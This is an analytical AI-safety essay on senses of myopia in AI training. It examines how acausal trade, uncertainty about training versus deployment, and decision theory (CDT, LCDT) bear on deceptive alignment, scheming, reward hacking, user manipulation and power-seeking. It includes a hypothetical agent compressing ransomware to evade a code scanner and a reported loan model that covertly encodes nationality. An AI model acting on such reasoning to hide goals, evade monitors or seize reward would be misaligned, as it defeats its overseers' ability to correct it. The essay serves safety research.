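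This kind of training is now standard, both for single replies and for long tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps. It makes the training signal no longer myopic at the level of single tokens. Credit can still stop at the end of a reply or a task, depending on where the episode ends. If a developer treats each reply as one step, as in MONA, training remains myopic across replies, though not across the tokens within each reply.

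Reinforcement learning may not need to create any new foresight. One commenter on *Steering Behaviour* expected it mostly to find predictions the model already makes about later text and use them to get reward. On that view, a mechanism for guessing a poet's rhyme could be used to get a grader's approval, with little change inside the network. Maar and colleagues found more planning in instruction-tuned models than in the original versions, but instruction tuning often combines several methods, so this doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The InstructGPT results don't isolate it either, because OpenAI had trained most of those models by supervised learning on human demonstrations and highly rated samples.

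The table shows which senses of myopia each part of the process meets. It leaves out absolute myopia and the per-episode objective because both describe the trained model's goal, which this evidence does not settle.

| | Myopic training | Indifference to future inputs | Output-only scoring | Myopic cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining signal, for each predicted token | Yes | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
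| Gradient flow between positions | No, later losses shape earlier computation | Yes, the text stays fixed | Yes | Does not apply |
| Internal computation | Does not apply | Open | Open | No, at least within a line of verse |
| Reinforcement learning on whole responses | Not between tokens; possible between responses | No, each token becomes a later input | Only if the grader ignores the response's effects | Does not apply |

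## Short-sighted goals and short-sighted reasoning

A language model that chooses a rhyme early is planning ahead, though its goal may extend no further than the next token. This planning can undo the protection that a short-sighted goal was meant to provide. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger describe agents whose goal includes only their current reward but that still behave patiently because of how they reason. Hubinger later worked with Adam Shimi on the opposite combination, an agent whose goal may extend far into the future but whose reasoning ignores certain ways of pursuing it.

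### Choosing with one's past self

An agent that counts only its current reward seems to do best by pressing Xu and Hubinger's button, which adds 1 to its reward now and subtracts 10 from the reward in the next episode. It can't change whether the agent in the previous episode pressed the button.

But suppose the agent expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does, and so to have made the same choice. The agent then gets 0 if both refrain and 1 − 10 = −9 if both press, so refraining looks better by 9, even though the agent doesn't care about the next episode. (The post's closing sentence on this case has "press" where the argument requires "refrain", apparently a leftover from an earlier set-up.) Xu and Hubinger call this *superrationality*. They also describe it as a deal in which each agent refrains if and only if the one before it did. Researchers call such a deal *acausal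 trade* because the agents never communicate and the later one cannot affect the earlier one.

The two choices don't have to match perfectly for refraining to be better. If they match with probability m, pressing is worth 1 − 10m and refraining is worth −10(1 − m), so refraining is better when m is above 0.55. That is only slightly higher than the 0.5 for two unrelated coin tosses.

*Non-myopia stories* (2023) tells the same story about an AI that collects stamps and gets a reward each evening for that day's stamps. Today's collector works to increase tomorrow's stamps because it takes this as a sign that yesterday's collector did the same for today. Every collector gains except the first, which has no predecessor to help it. The first may still help its successor, since it may not know it is first. In the button example, if the agents' choices match perfectly, pressing is worth 1 to the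 first agent and −9 to any other, so an agent should press only if it is more than 90% sure of being first.

Whether an agent accepts this argument depends on its *decision theory*, the rule it uses to choose an action given its beliefs and goals. *Causal decision theory* ranks actions by what they cause. Pressing earns 1 more whatever the predecessor did, so a causal agent presses. *Evidential decision theory* also counts what an action would reveal about things it cannot affect, so an evidential agent refrains. *Functional decision theory* has the agent choose as if it were deciding for everyone who follows the same reasoning, and also recommends refraining. Schwarz gives an extreme example, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see a million dollars in one box and can also take a thousand dollars from the other. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, but functional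 decision theory still recommends leaving the thousand dollars, because a predictor would have put nothing in the million-dollar box for agents who take both.

All of these agents could have the same goal, with a discount factor of 0. The Q-learning agents that Krueger and colleagues tested made a crude version of the evidential inference by averaging the rewards that had followed each action.

How the reward is calculated can also matter. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that wants a high score from an overseer, who scores each action by how much money the overseer expects it to have made. In this example of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 90% of the time, and the boxes hold $1,000 and $1 million. If the overseer eventually sees the money, the agent's own decision theory determines the choice.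 An evidential agent takes one box, because it expects $900,000 from one box and $101,000 from both, while a causal agent takes both. If the overseer sees only the choice, each action has a fixed score, and the overseer's decision theory determines what the agent does. MONA is closer to the second case when the overseer judges an action before seeing its results. The agent's relation to its past selves then matters only if those past selves could have affected the overseer's judgement.

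Applying the argument to deceptive alignment requires saying what the agent gains. The obvious candidate, according to Xu and Hubinger, is existence. If earlier versions of a model had openly pursued its goal, training might have changed the model so much that the current version would never have existed. The current version may then behave well because it treats its own good behavior as evidence that earlier versions behaved well too. Another candidate is deployment, which is unlikely for any one version but could be very valuable to it.

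### Whether training removes the habit

*Non-myopia stories* argues that short-sighted training should select against such trades, because an agent that cooperates gives up reward that a less cooperative agent would collect. It allows two exceptions. Training can't correct a model that is no longer being trained, and it would favour a trade that happened to raise the current reward, for instance by making a badly aligned model behave well.

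*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports an experiment on a related case, in which the other player is a copy acting at the same time. The researchers gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 32 prompts, including one in which two market vendors each decide whether to hold or slash their price. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. In a sample answer from the first training step, Kimi reasoned that an identical vendor reading the same sheet would reach the same conclusion, and held its price.

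For each prompt, the researchers collected 16 answers, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperating answer is scored against seven others that cooperate and eight that defect, so it gets (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. Each defecting answer gets 16/15, or about 1.07. Training therefore strengthens defection, even though every answer would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected.

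After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On a benchmark of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential theory to agreeing only with causal theory, and 2 did the reverse. Models without such training may lean the other way. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in all 100 samples.

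The researchers designed the set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that companies train on games that match this one so directly. In more varied training, the pressure could be much weaker. A model's stated opinions about decision theory may also differ from how it chooses when it isn't discussing the subject. But the experiment supports the view that training on individual actions discourages cooperation between copies.

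### Not knowing which step it is

An agent can also refrain for purely causal reasons if it is unsure of its place in the sequence. Xu and Hubinger change the button so that pressing it takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 presses. An agent that gives itself a probability p of being past step 1,000 expects 1 − 10p from pressing, because it would lose 10 itself if it were past that step. It refrains once p is above 10%. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be at any step presses if the sequence has 1,100 steps (p is about 9%) and refrains if it has 1,200 (p is about 17%).

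They make the same point with a prisoner's dilemma in which Alice and Bob may have their actions swapped after they choose:

| | No swapping | Swapped half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 each | 1 each |
| One cooperates, one defects | −1 for the cooperator, 2 for the defector | 0.5 each on average |
| Both defect | −1 each | −1 each |

Without swapping, Alice gains by defecting if Bob cooperates, and loses nothing by defecting if he defects. With swapping, cooperating is better for her whatever Bob does, because her defection may count as his. This holds for any chance of a swap above one in three. Xu and Hubinger compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people choose fair rules because they don't know which position in society they will have.

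A model that can't tell whether it is in training or deployment is in a similar position. It might behave well because the benefit of doing so in some of the situations it could be in outweighs what it gives up in the others.

The third argument uses two buttons. STOP gives the agent a reward of 1 and ends the environment. DEFERENCE takes 1 from the agent and gives 10 to the agent of the previous episode. An agent facing this choice already exists, so it seems it should press STOP and take the 1. But its predecessor may have let the environment continue only because it predicted a successor that would defer. If the current agent thinks it might *be* that prediction, in a simulation run by its predecessor, it has a reason to defer. Philosophers call such cases *counterfactual mugging*, because the agent gives something up for the sake of a situation that may not be the real one. Xu and Hubinger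 note that full simulation may be rare, but that a predecessor could probably work out what its successor would do without it. A deployed model might reason this way about whether it would exist if it didn't serve the goals of earlier versions, and decide to serve them, especially if it had to give up little to do so.

### Some short-sighted goal fits any behaviour

Xu and Hubinger also point out that an agent can be myopic about things other than reward. For example, an agent with the short-sighted goal of not pressing the button would refrain at every step without any clever reasoning.

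The same method works for any sequence of actions. The goal gives 1 point at each step for doing exactly what the agent did at that step, and 0 for anything else. No step's score depends on a later one, so the goal is absolutely myopic. The robot that goes to corner A in two training runs and then to its preferred corner B in the next three would make the same five trips under a goal that scores each run separately and rewards A in the first two runs and B afterwards. Knowing only that the robot's goal was short-sighted would therefore not rule out this behaviour. Xu and Hubinger conclude that knowing an agent is myopic is never enough to guarantee that it is safe.

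A more realistic example is a model whose goal at every step is to do well by the standards of its training process. It would be myopic and score very well, but it would still be unsafe. Xu and Hubinger think such goals are unlikely in practice. The goal of doing well in training seems more complicated than most objectives developers train for, and they don't expect gradient descent to find a series of small improvements that leads to it. This assumption about which goals training produces doesn't follow from the definition of myopia.

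### A deliberately limited decision theory

Most of these problems arise because the agent is "too smart", in Xu and Hubinger's phrase. They suggest looking for a *dumb decision theory*, one that would leave an agent unable to follow the arguments, and set out five requirements, which causal decision theory comes close to meeting. The last column of the table gives the view of a later commenter on the post, who asked whether current policy-gradient training would produce the same behaviour in agents that seek only reward.

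| The agent must | Causal decision theory | Current training |
|---|---|---|
| Defect against copies of itself, and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | Meets this | Favours this, in suitable environments |
| Cheat on acausal deals, and be unable to commit itself in advance | Meets this | Favours the corresponding choice in Parfit's hitchhiker |
| Never reason about which agent or step it might be | Might meet this | Exerts little or no pressure |
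| Refuse counterfactual muggings | Meets this | Favours this, in suitable environments |
| Never turn itself into an agent that breaks these rules, or build one | Fails | Hard to guarantee |

(In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that she will pay him once she is safe. Defecting means not paying.)

Causal decision theory fails the last requirement because it can recommend its own replacement. Suppose a causal agent learns that it will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, and that the predictor will examine it tonight. If it rewrites itself this afternoon as an agent that takes one box, the rewrite will *cause* a more favorable prediction, and it can expect $900,000 instead of $101,000. Oesterheld notes that evidential decision theory also recommends changing to a slightly different theory. An absolutely myopic agent has a motive to change its theory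 only if the change benefits it within the current step, so a short-sighted goal helps here. But Xu and Hubinger want the decision theory to stay in place by itself, and they treat that as a separate property from having a short time horizon.

The third requirement may be harder to meet than it looks. One commenter objected that an agent can be sure of its place and still be wrong, for example by believing it is in a simulation. The designers need an agent that firmly believes humans created it and that no other intelligence arranged for those humans to exist. The commenter doubted that anyone can instill such a specific belief. Xu and Hubinger had suggested that BoMAI's habit of planning with only its most probable world model might help. The commenter replied that this works only against possibilities the agent considers unlikely, so an agent that thinks it is probably in a simulation would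 plan as if it were in one.

The same commenter was uneasy about depending on AI systems that are more capable than people in many ways but permanently stupid in a few. One of the post's defenders replied that such an agent needn't seem stupid to itself. It could think that agents that trade acausally were giving up utility for nothing. But he admitted that the trading agents would do better in the decision problems they were likely to meet.

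### Leaving other agents out of the calculation

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), by Shimi and Hubinger, proposes a precise rule for short-sighted reasoning called "lonely causal decision theory" (LCDT). The agent models the world as a diagram of points joined by causal arrows, with some points labelled as agents' decisions. Before choosing, it deletes the last arrow on every path from its own decision to another decision. It then picks the action with the best consequences in the edited diagram. Its own later decisions count as decisions by other agents, so it treats them as beyond its influence too.

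In place of the deleted arrows, the agent uses a fixed guess, or *prior*, about what it will do. It works out how others would behave on average given that guess, and this prediction stays the same whatever the agent actually chooses.

A model in training provides a simple case. It can behave well or openly pursue its own goal, which is worth 1 to it immediately. An overseer then decides whether to deploy it, and deployment is worth 10. The diagram has one arrow from the model's action straight to its utility, and a second path that goes from the action to the overseer's decision and then to utility. Suppose the overseer deploys a well-behaved model 90% of the time and an openly misaligned one 10% of the time. LCDT deletes the arrow from the action to the overseer. If the model's prior gives each action an even chance, the deployment rate becomes 50% in both cases:

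| | Value under causal decision theory | Value under LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves well | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Pursues its own goal | 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |

The causal model hides its goal, while the LCDT model reveals it. A different prior would not change this. If the model were 90% sure that it would behave well, the deployment rate would be 82% and the values would be 8.2 and 9.2, still 1 apart.

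Both models are equally aimed at deployment, so the goal in this example is as long-term as a deceptive system's. LCDT instead restricts the reasoning. The model may still have learned that overseers respond to its actions, because the deletion applies only when it makes a decision, not when it learns.

Shimi and Hubinger also test the rule on a problem in which the agent doesn't know whether it is in training or deployment. Defecting earns 1 in training and ends the run, while defecting in deployment earns 4. Cooperating moves the agent on to the next decision, and an agent that never defects earns nothing. With one decision of each kind, an agent that defects with probability d expects to earn d + 4d(1 − d). Always defecting earns 1, but defecting with probability 5/8 earns about 1.56 on average, so a planner would sometimes cooperate in training in order to defect later. (The post gives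 the probability as 1/3, which is the answer to a well-known puzzle with different payoffs.) An LCDT agent believes that its action in training can have no effect through the overseer, so it considers only the case in which it is already deployed. Defecting earns 4 in that case, so the agent always defects, including in training, where people can see it.

A weaker version of the rule deletes an arrow only after the path has passed through one other decision. This version fails because it lets the agent take account of its effect on the next decision-maker, which is enough for deception. In another variant, the agent assumes that nobody else can influence anyone either, but then it can't model people who work together.

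### What the rule leaves in place

LCDT does not shorten the agent's horizon, as Xu and Hubinger's button test shows. Pressing the button lowers the next episode's reward directly, not through anyone's decision, so LCDT does not make the agent ignore this effect. If the agent's goal covers both episodes, pressing is worth −9 and the agent refrains. An LCDT agent with a patient goal would therefore fail the test, although it would reveal a bad goal to an overseer. An absolutely myopic causal agent passes the test and also has nothing to gain from waiting for deployment.

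The uncertain-position argument also holds for an LCDT agent. Suppose pressing causes a loss to everyone after step 1,000, and no one makes a decision between the press and the loss. The agent then refrains once it assigns more than a 10% probability to being after step 1,000.

Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that an LCDT agent could also carry out a long-term plan over many decisions. Their example is a paperclip factory. Suppose starting the factory has a payoff of −1 now, and finishing it will have a payoff of 10. The agent believes it can't influence whether its later self tries to finish the factory, but it can influence whether there is a half-built factory to finish. If its prior probability that its later self will do the work is p, starting is worth 10p − 1, so the agent starts when p is above 0.1. This works only if no other agent's decision lies between its action and the half-built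 factory. If it had to persuade a builder, it would expect persuasion to achieve nothing.

The result depends on the agent's prior about its own future actions. One commenter pointed out that an agent that expects to do nothing from now on would never begin a plan with several steps. But careful thinking also takes several steps, so this agent would see no point in gathering information or working through a problem. An agent that expects its later self to decide much as it does now could think properly, but it could also build the factory. Shimi said he didn't know where the prior should come from.

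The rule also prevents the agent from doing some useful things. It would have no reason to ask a person to open a door. If its reward comes from a human's approval, it expects the same approval whatever it does, so it rates every answer equally. An LCDT agent would therefore be useless under MONA with a human overseer. It could still respond to approval from a fixed program, as long as it didn't label that program as an agent.

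### Deciding what counts as an agent

The protection depends entirely on the labels. If the model represents a person as a mass of neurons, with no single part that is an agent, the rule deletes nothing and the agent can still deceive that person. A commenter imagined an agent that accepted it could never influence a human, but had found inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets" that produced convenient results.

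Shimi and Hubinger offer partial answers. The idea of an agent may be natural enough that a good model learns it anyway, particularly a language model, since so much text is about people with intentions. Training might also teach the system to copy the human habit of seeing agents everywhere. Labelling too many things as agents makes the system less capable but doesn't remove the protection.

Correct labels would not prevent every workaround. Joe Collman, another commenter, described a person who is about to press button A or button B. The agent swaps the wires so that each button does what the other did. Under the rule, it hasn't influenced the person's decision, but it has changed what the decision achieves. Shimi replied that this would be open defection, because an agent that thinks it can't affect its overseer has no reason to hide the wiring. Collman agreed that the agent wouldn't put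 effort into hiding anything, but added that it wouldn't put effort into revealing anything either. Developers who keep correcting the tricks they notice may end up with an agent that uses tricks they don't notice.

Another commenter raised the case of a hostile system that runs a thousand copies of the LCDT agent and rewards them for some action. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any one of the copies, it puts its chance of being the original at only 1 in 1,001, and may act to earn the copies' reward. The rule doesn't prevent this, because a program too simple to be considered an agent can hand out the reward.

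### Planning with a model one knows to be false

Collman's main objection to LCDT used the example of someone flying a kite. The person can move the kite left or right, or gesticulate angrily. The agent can make a pleasant remark or burn the kite, and its prior probability of burning it is 10%. It therefore expects the person to have a kite to move 90% of the time. Under LCDT, the agent keeps this expectation even while it considers burning the kite, so it has to imagine someone steering a kite that no longer exists.

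Collman argued that nearly everything an agent does in the real world changes what other people can do later. An LCDT agent must therefore either believe that almost none of its actions have effects or plan with a self-contradictory model of the world. The contradiction also makes its conclusions depend on how someone drew the causal diagram. For example, if the agent burns a person's kite, it will conclude that the kite survives if the diagram bases the kite's existence on whether the person can fly it, but not if the diagram bases it on whether the agent burned it.

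Hubinger accepted the incoherence but argued that it appears only when the agent makes a decision, so it does not damage what the agent learns, and that it is harmless in the tasks he had in mind. The commenter who had imagined the miming pointed out that the edited model would always give each action some score, but warned that the scores could be strange enough to lead to ineffective or dangerous choices.

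Some of those choices would be bad for the agent itself. Collman suggested that it might delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes that its future self will act the same way whatever it does now. More generally, it would accept any amount of harm that passes through other agents in exchange for a tiny gain that doesn't. Hubinger replied that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, and that such an agent need not be aligned. He said that if it is going to delete itself, it will do so in training, where the developers can correct it.

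One commenter questioned whether the agent would keep the rule, since a system able to learn causal models would notice that the deleted arrows belonged there. Hubinger answered that it should notice, but that this wouldn't matter. An LCDT agent would conclude that changing itself achieves nothing, because the effects would have to pass through its later decisions. The rule thus removes the motive that leads a causal agent to replace its decision theory, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to avoid such a change, as the disk-space example shows.

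### Imitating something far-sighted

Hubinger had imitation in mind. His example is HCH, an idealized process in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Nobody could run HCH directly, but an AI system might predict its answers. The agent's only goal is for its output to match HCH's. It can do this without influencing anyone, so LCDT deletes no causal link the agent needs. Neither deleting itself nor deceiving its overseer would help it match. An ordinary causal agent, by contrast, might alter its internal model of HCH so that HCH always gave the same easily predicted answer.

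Collman then asked how the agent would make its predictions. An accurate simulation of people consulting people will probably contain parts that count as agents, and the agent would think that its adjustments to the rest of the simulation couldn't affect those parts, so it would tune the simulation badly. Hubinger called this a real concern. He hoped that the agent could predict HCH by methods that involve no agents, which would also be safer, but he conceded that this might be impossible to do efficiently. Collman doubted that the distinction between methods with and without agents could hold, because a simulation that gives the same answers as an agent in every situation behaves like an agent, whatever its parts are.

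Several readers questioned whether any of this should be called myopia. One said it was odd to use the word for a system that, as long as no other agent is involved, still plans for its future impact. Shimi suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia" instead, which the reader thought were better but still misleading.

The disagreement came up again that November, when Hubinger, posting as evhub, cited LCDT in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021) as an example of what a capable but non-deceptive agent could look like. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a system that designs a machine to work over hours and days is doing far-sighted work, whatever its parts look like. Hubinger agreed that the system would have to reason about distant consequences. In his sense it would still be myopic, because it would use that reasoning only to work out which answer matched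 HCH's and would have no preference about the answer's later effects.

Other commenters pressed him on whether training could separate the two. If HCH would deceive people, a good imitation would too, and Hubinger answered that he would choose something to imitate that wouldn't. Ngo asked why a system trained to imitate HCH would not take on HCH's long-term goals, since it has to do long-term planning anyway. Hubinger agreed that ordinary training on imitation would most likely give the system some other goal. He planned to find a way to recognize the right kind of agent by examining its internals, and to use it early in training, before the model could deceive.

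## Which sense each safety argument needs

The original button in *Open Problems with Myopia* does not separate all the senses of myopia, but five variants of it together give each sense its own pattern of choices:

- Same episode: pressing earns 1 now and costs 10 one step later, before the episode ends.
- Next episode: the cost falls in the next episode, as in the original.
- Harder question: pressing makes the agent's next question harder, so it scores 10 less on that question.
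- Own truth: the agent publishes a forecast that changes the event. Pressing stands for announcing 0.7, the only accurate forecast in the earlier example. Refraining stands for announcing 0.8, which scores better because of how the world reacts.
- Copies: the cost falls in the next episode, and the agent expects its predecessor to have chosen as it does now.

"Open" means that the sense alone does not settle what the agent does.

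| | Same episode | Next episode | Harder question | Own truth | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute myopia | Presses | Presses | Presses | Refrains | Open |
| Per-episode objective | Refrains | Presses | Open | Refrains | Open |
| Output-only objective | Presses | Presses | Presses | Presses | Presses |
| Indifference to future inputs | Open | Open | Presses | Open | Open |
| Myopic training | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
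| Myopic cognition (LCDT, with a patient goal) | Refrains | Refrains | Open | Open | Refrains |

An absolutely myopic agent ignores any reduction in its later rewards. It still shifts its forecast to 0.8, because the world's reaction changes the score for its current forecast. When the agent has copies, its choice depends on its decision theory. It presses if it uses causal decision theory and refrains if it uses evidential decision theory.

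A per-episode objective gives the same results except when the penalty falls inside the episode, which makes pressing worth 1 − 10 = −9. The agent has reason to avoid a harder question only if that question belongs to the current episode.

The output-only row assumes a standard that gives pressing 1 point and, for forecasts, scores accuracy with the world taken as given. The row would change under another standard. For example, an agent whose only goal is to do what a prudent person would do refrains whenever that person would, even though it doesn't care about the loss that pressing causes. A refusal to press therefore doesn't prove that an agent has a long-term goal. Hubinger still counts acausal trade among the problems that output-only agents face. One way it could arise is that an earlier agent can affect how well the present one meets its standard, for example by leaving it easier questions.

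Indifference to future inputs determines the agent's choice only in the variant where the penalty comes through a future input. Myopic training affects what the updates favour but guarantees nothing about the trained agent. With γ at 0, a plain policy-gradient method favours pressing in every variant except the forecast, where it favours a forecast of 0.8 and ordinary supervised training favours 0.7.

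The argument in the last row depends on a specific rule for which consequences to ignore, since myopic cognition can leave out any of them. A patient LCDT agent counts any harm that doesn't pass through another agent's decision, so it doesn't press the original button. If a person chooses the harder question in response to the press, the agent ignores that link and presses. If a fixed program chooses it, the agent doesn't press. In the forecast example, the agent's announcement may be inaccurate. If the reaction comes from readers' decisions and the agent's prior is that it will announce 0.5 on average, it calculates and announces a probability of 0.65, but that announcement makes the true probability 0.6875.

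### The form of the arguments

The safety arguments that rely on myopia have roughly the same form:

1. A certain failure pays only through a certain kind of effect.
2. The system gives that effect no weight.
3. The system does only what pays.

It follows that the system will not fail in that way. The arguments differ in which effect premise 2 must exclude. Premise 3 is an idealization, because a system can also do harm by mistake or out of habit, and no sense of myopia prevents such harm.

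A safety argument that works for a loose sense of myopia usually works for a stricter one too. For instance, an absolutely myopic agent ignores everything after the episode, as a per-episode agent does. The loosest sufficient sense is still worth finding, because stricter myopia may reduce capability more and be harder to instill.

| Failure | It pays only through | Weakest sufficient sense | Where it must hold |
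|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive alignment | Events after the episode | Per-episode objective, with limits on reasoning | Goal and reasoning |
| Changing future users or data | Scores on later inputs | Indifference to future inputs | Signal, and the goal if the system has one |
| Manipulating the present user | The user's reaction | Output-only objective | Goal |
| Learning a multi-step reward hack | Reward at a later step | Myopic training, with approval that ignores outcomes | Signal |
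| Seizing power | Control that arrives in time to be useful | Per-episode objective in a sealed environment, otherwise an output-only objective | Goal |
| Influencing an overseer instead of imitating one | The overseer's reaction | Output-only objective | Goal |

### Deceptive alignment

Carlsmith uses "scheming" to mean that a model performs well in training in order to gain power later for itself or other AI systems. He holds that scheming requires goals that extend beyond the episode. A deceptive model benefits only after the episode ends, when nobody can modify it. A model with a per-episode objective gives no weight to what happens then, so it has no reason to wait.

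The model's goal itself has to be myopic. A training signal that stops at the end of the episode doesn't guarantee this. In Carlsmith's counterexample, developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model's goal could become collecting coins within the ten minutes or over all time, and the wider goal might score just as well in training. He compares this with evolution. Some people plan for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, even though evolution has run for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected people for those effects.

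*Non-myopia stories* calls the per-episode sense "episodic myopia" and treats a model that cares about later episodes as a sign of a flaw in training. If that is right, the flaw can be hard to see. For example, the developers of the coin collector may have rewarded exactly what they intended.

Hubinger's claim that even absolute myopia cannot prevent deceptive alignment seems to contradict this, since absolute myopia is the stricter condition. Part of the difference is that the short argument assumes the model considers only what its action will cause and knows which episode it is in. Without those assumptions, a model with no interest in the future may behave well because it treats its choice as evidence about earlier versions of itself, or because it can't tell training from deployment. Premise 3 therefore requires limits on how the model reasons, which a discount factor can't provide.

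The rest of the difference comes from Hubinger's worry about goals over world states. Carlsmith describes a goal that avoids this problem. A model might want each reply to be honest without caring about the reply's consequences. Its concern would end within the episode, even though this output-only objective has no discount factor or time limit that training could get wrong.

A per-episode objective also protects only against plans that outlast the incentivized episode.

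### Two routes to goals beyond the episode

Carlsmith describes two ways in which training on short episodes could still produce a goal that extends past them.

On one route, the goal arises for reasons unrelated to deception, and the model later works out that a high score in training would serve it. He calls such goals *training-game-independent*. The coin collector may acquire its wider goal before it knows that other episodes exist, when the wider and narrower goals lead to the same behaviour. The goal could also come later. A model being trained as a scientist might understand its situation without yet aiming for a high score. Its goals might then keep changing until it wants to understand as much of the universe as it can, and only after that would it realise that a high score now would help.

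There are some reasons to expect this. A model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may simply have the goal of solving it, since training would have to add a time limit to that goal. It is also unclear how models represent time. If training allows 100 clicks per task, the model may learn a limit in clicks, which could cover a few minutes with one user and several days with another. And a model that starts with a mix of short-term impulses might reflect on them and conclude that its real goal is long-term. Carlsmith is wary of this last argument because he worries that AI safety researchers, many of whom reached long-term goals by reflection, will assume that any rational system would do the same.

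The main reason to doubt that training would produce a wide goal is that the model loses reward whenever it acts on one. Suppose the mathematics model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within the next century. Training penalizes it because it hasn't solved the problem. Developers can also create such situations deliberately, by offering the coin collector fewer coins now in exchange for more later and penalizing it when it accepts.

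This works only until the model understands how it is trained. After that, a model with the wide goal may refuse the offer so that it can keep that goal. Xu and Hubinger's button test has the same weakness. A patient agent that recognizes what the experimenters are looking for can press the button and accept the loss of 10 in the next episode in order to keep its goal.

On the other route, the long-term goal arises *because* it makes the model try to score well in training. Carlsmith calls these goals *training-game-dependent*. Suppose a model wants to satisfy its curiosity within the episode, and this earns less than the maximum reward. Gradient descent could improve the score by making the model want to be helpful, or want reward itself. But it could also make the curiosity longer-term, until the model performs well so that it can learn more after training. Short episodes don't prevent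 this, because the longer-term goal raises reward within each one.

This route is difficult because gradient descent moves in small steps and follows only improvements that small steps can reveal. A slightly longer horizon may bring no benefit if the model still couldn't escape modification within it. Carlsmith gives the example of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. It seems that no tiny change to his synapses would turn him into someone who plans for the far future. Carlsmith doesn't rule the route out, though, because a network has so many parameters that intuitions about what small steps can reach are unreliable, as they were when people thought that eyes could not evolve. In a mixed case, one long-term drive among many produces a little scheming, and training then strengthens it.

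The two routes call for different precautions. Early temptations like those offered to the coin collector work against goals that arise independently. The dependent route makes most sense for a model that already understands its training, so delaying that understanding would help block this route.

Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance that a model will scheme if it is goal-directed, understands its situation, is somewhat above human level, and was trained by standard methods on long, varied real-world tasks. He thinks shorter tasks might reduce the risk. Longer episodes don't directly reward a model for caring about what happens after they end, but they may give it more of the habits of thought that a schemer needs.

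Training on short episodes can even favour long-term goals. Suppose an overseer immediately rewards a model for decisions that look good for a company's long-term profit. If the overseer judges those decisions well enough, the highest-scoring model may be one that actually pursues long-term profit. MONA's far-sighted approval is this kind of feedback, so although MONA stops training from rewarding multi-step hacks, it might encourage the sort of goal that deceptive alignment requires. The two-step language-model tasks in *MONA* were very unlikely to reveal such a goal.

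### Manipulating users or data

A system that changes its future users or data benefits by scoring better on later inputs. If it has no incentive to affect which inputs it receives, this benefit gives it no reason to make such changes. Indifference to future inputs is therefore enough for this safety argument, almost by definition. That indifference must be a property of the training signal if the learner is too simple to have goals, and of the system's own goals if it has them.

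The signal here includes every stage at which developers choose between models. A discount factor of 0 in the gradient updates is not enough, as Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training show. Carlsmith gives a starker example, in which developers train a thousand agents on a hundred games of StarCraft each, with ordinary updates along the way, and keep the agent that does best in the final game. If an agent could give up earlier games to do better in the final one, selection would favour it. He adds that such outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. He considers the loosest of them, such as researchers trying several algorithms and keeping the best, weak enough to ignore when estimating the chance of scheming. Selection between models may matter more for a recommender, because a company can repeat the comparison every month for years.

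Manipulating the user can be rewarded within the current conversation, so neither indifference to later inputs nor absolute myopia removes the incentive to do it. The models that Williams and Carroll trained on simulated users' ratings, for example, could get high ratings before the conversation ended. An output-only objective removes the incentive because it doesn't score an answer by the reaction to it.

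Even that doesn't rule out influence without an incentive. The forecaster whose honest predictions settle on a 90% chance of a bank run has no incentive to influence the banks' customers, but its predictions still affect what they do.

### Multi-step reward hacking

This argument is about what training reinforces. MONA doesn't credit a step for later reward, so a preparatory step gets no extra reinforcement unless the overseer sees special merit in it.

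*MONA* describes a possible near-future case in which developers train an agent to make money with a computer, and it discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A scanner on outgoing code catches the ransomware. Ordinary training against the scanner might then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Compression helps the agent only if the email gets through and somebody pays, so its value lies entirely in later rewards.

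Myopic training is enough for this argument only if approval also ignores outcomes. Without that condition, the loan task is a counterexample. In its data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. The model first learned a version of this hack that needed little coordination between the summary and the decision, and later a better version that needed more. One-step training also reinforced slanted summaries when approval came from a fixed model's decision.

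*MONA* claims only to remove an incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. It notes that a model to which developers have given a "character" may pursue hacks that this training never encouraged. To conclude that the finished model will not carry out such a hack, a developer also needs a premise about the model's goal.

### Seizing power

Taking control of resources or institutions requires effort and risks discovery, so it is worthwhile only if the agent can use what it gains for something it cares about. An agent that cares only about what happens before the gains arrive has no reason to try.

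Whether a per-episode objective removes the incentive to gain outside influence depends on the agent's surroundings. BoMAI's sealed room is designed so that any outside influence comes too late to affect the episode's reward. Without the room, the objective alone is not enough. Carlsmith considers a model that seeks reward on month-long episodes. It would have an incentive to join an attempt to seize control of the reward process if doing so would increase its reward within the month. Absolute myopia can also fail if a single action can overwrite the stored reward.

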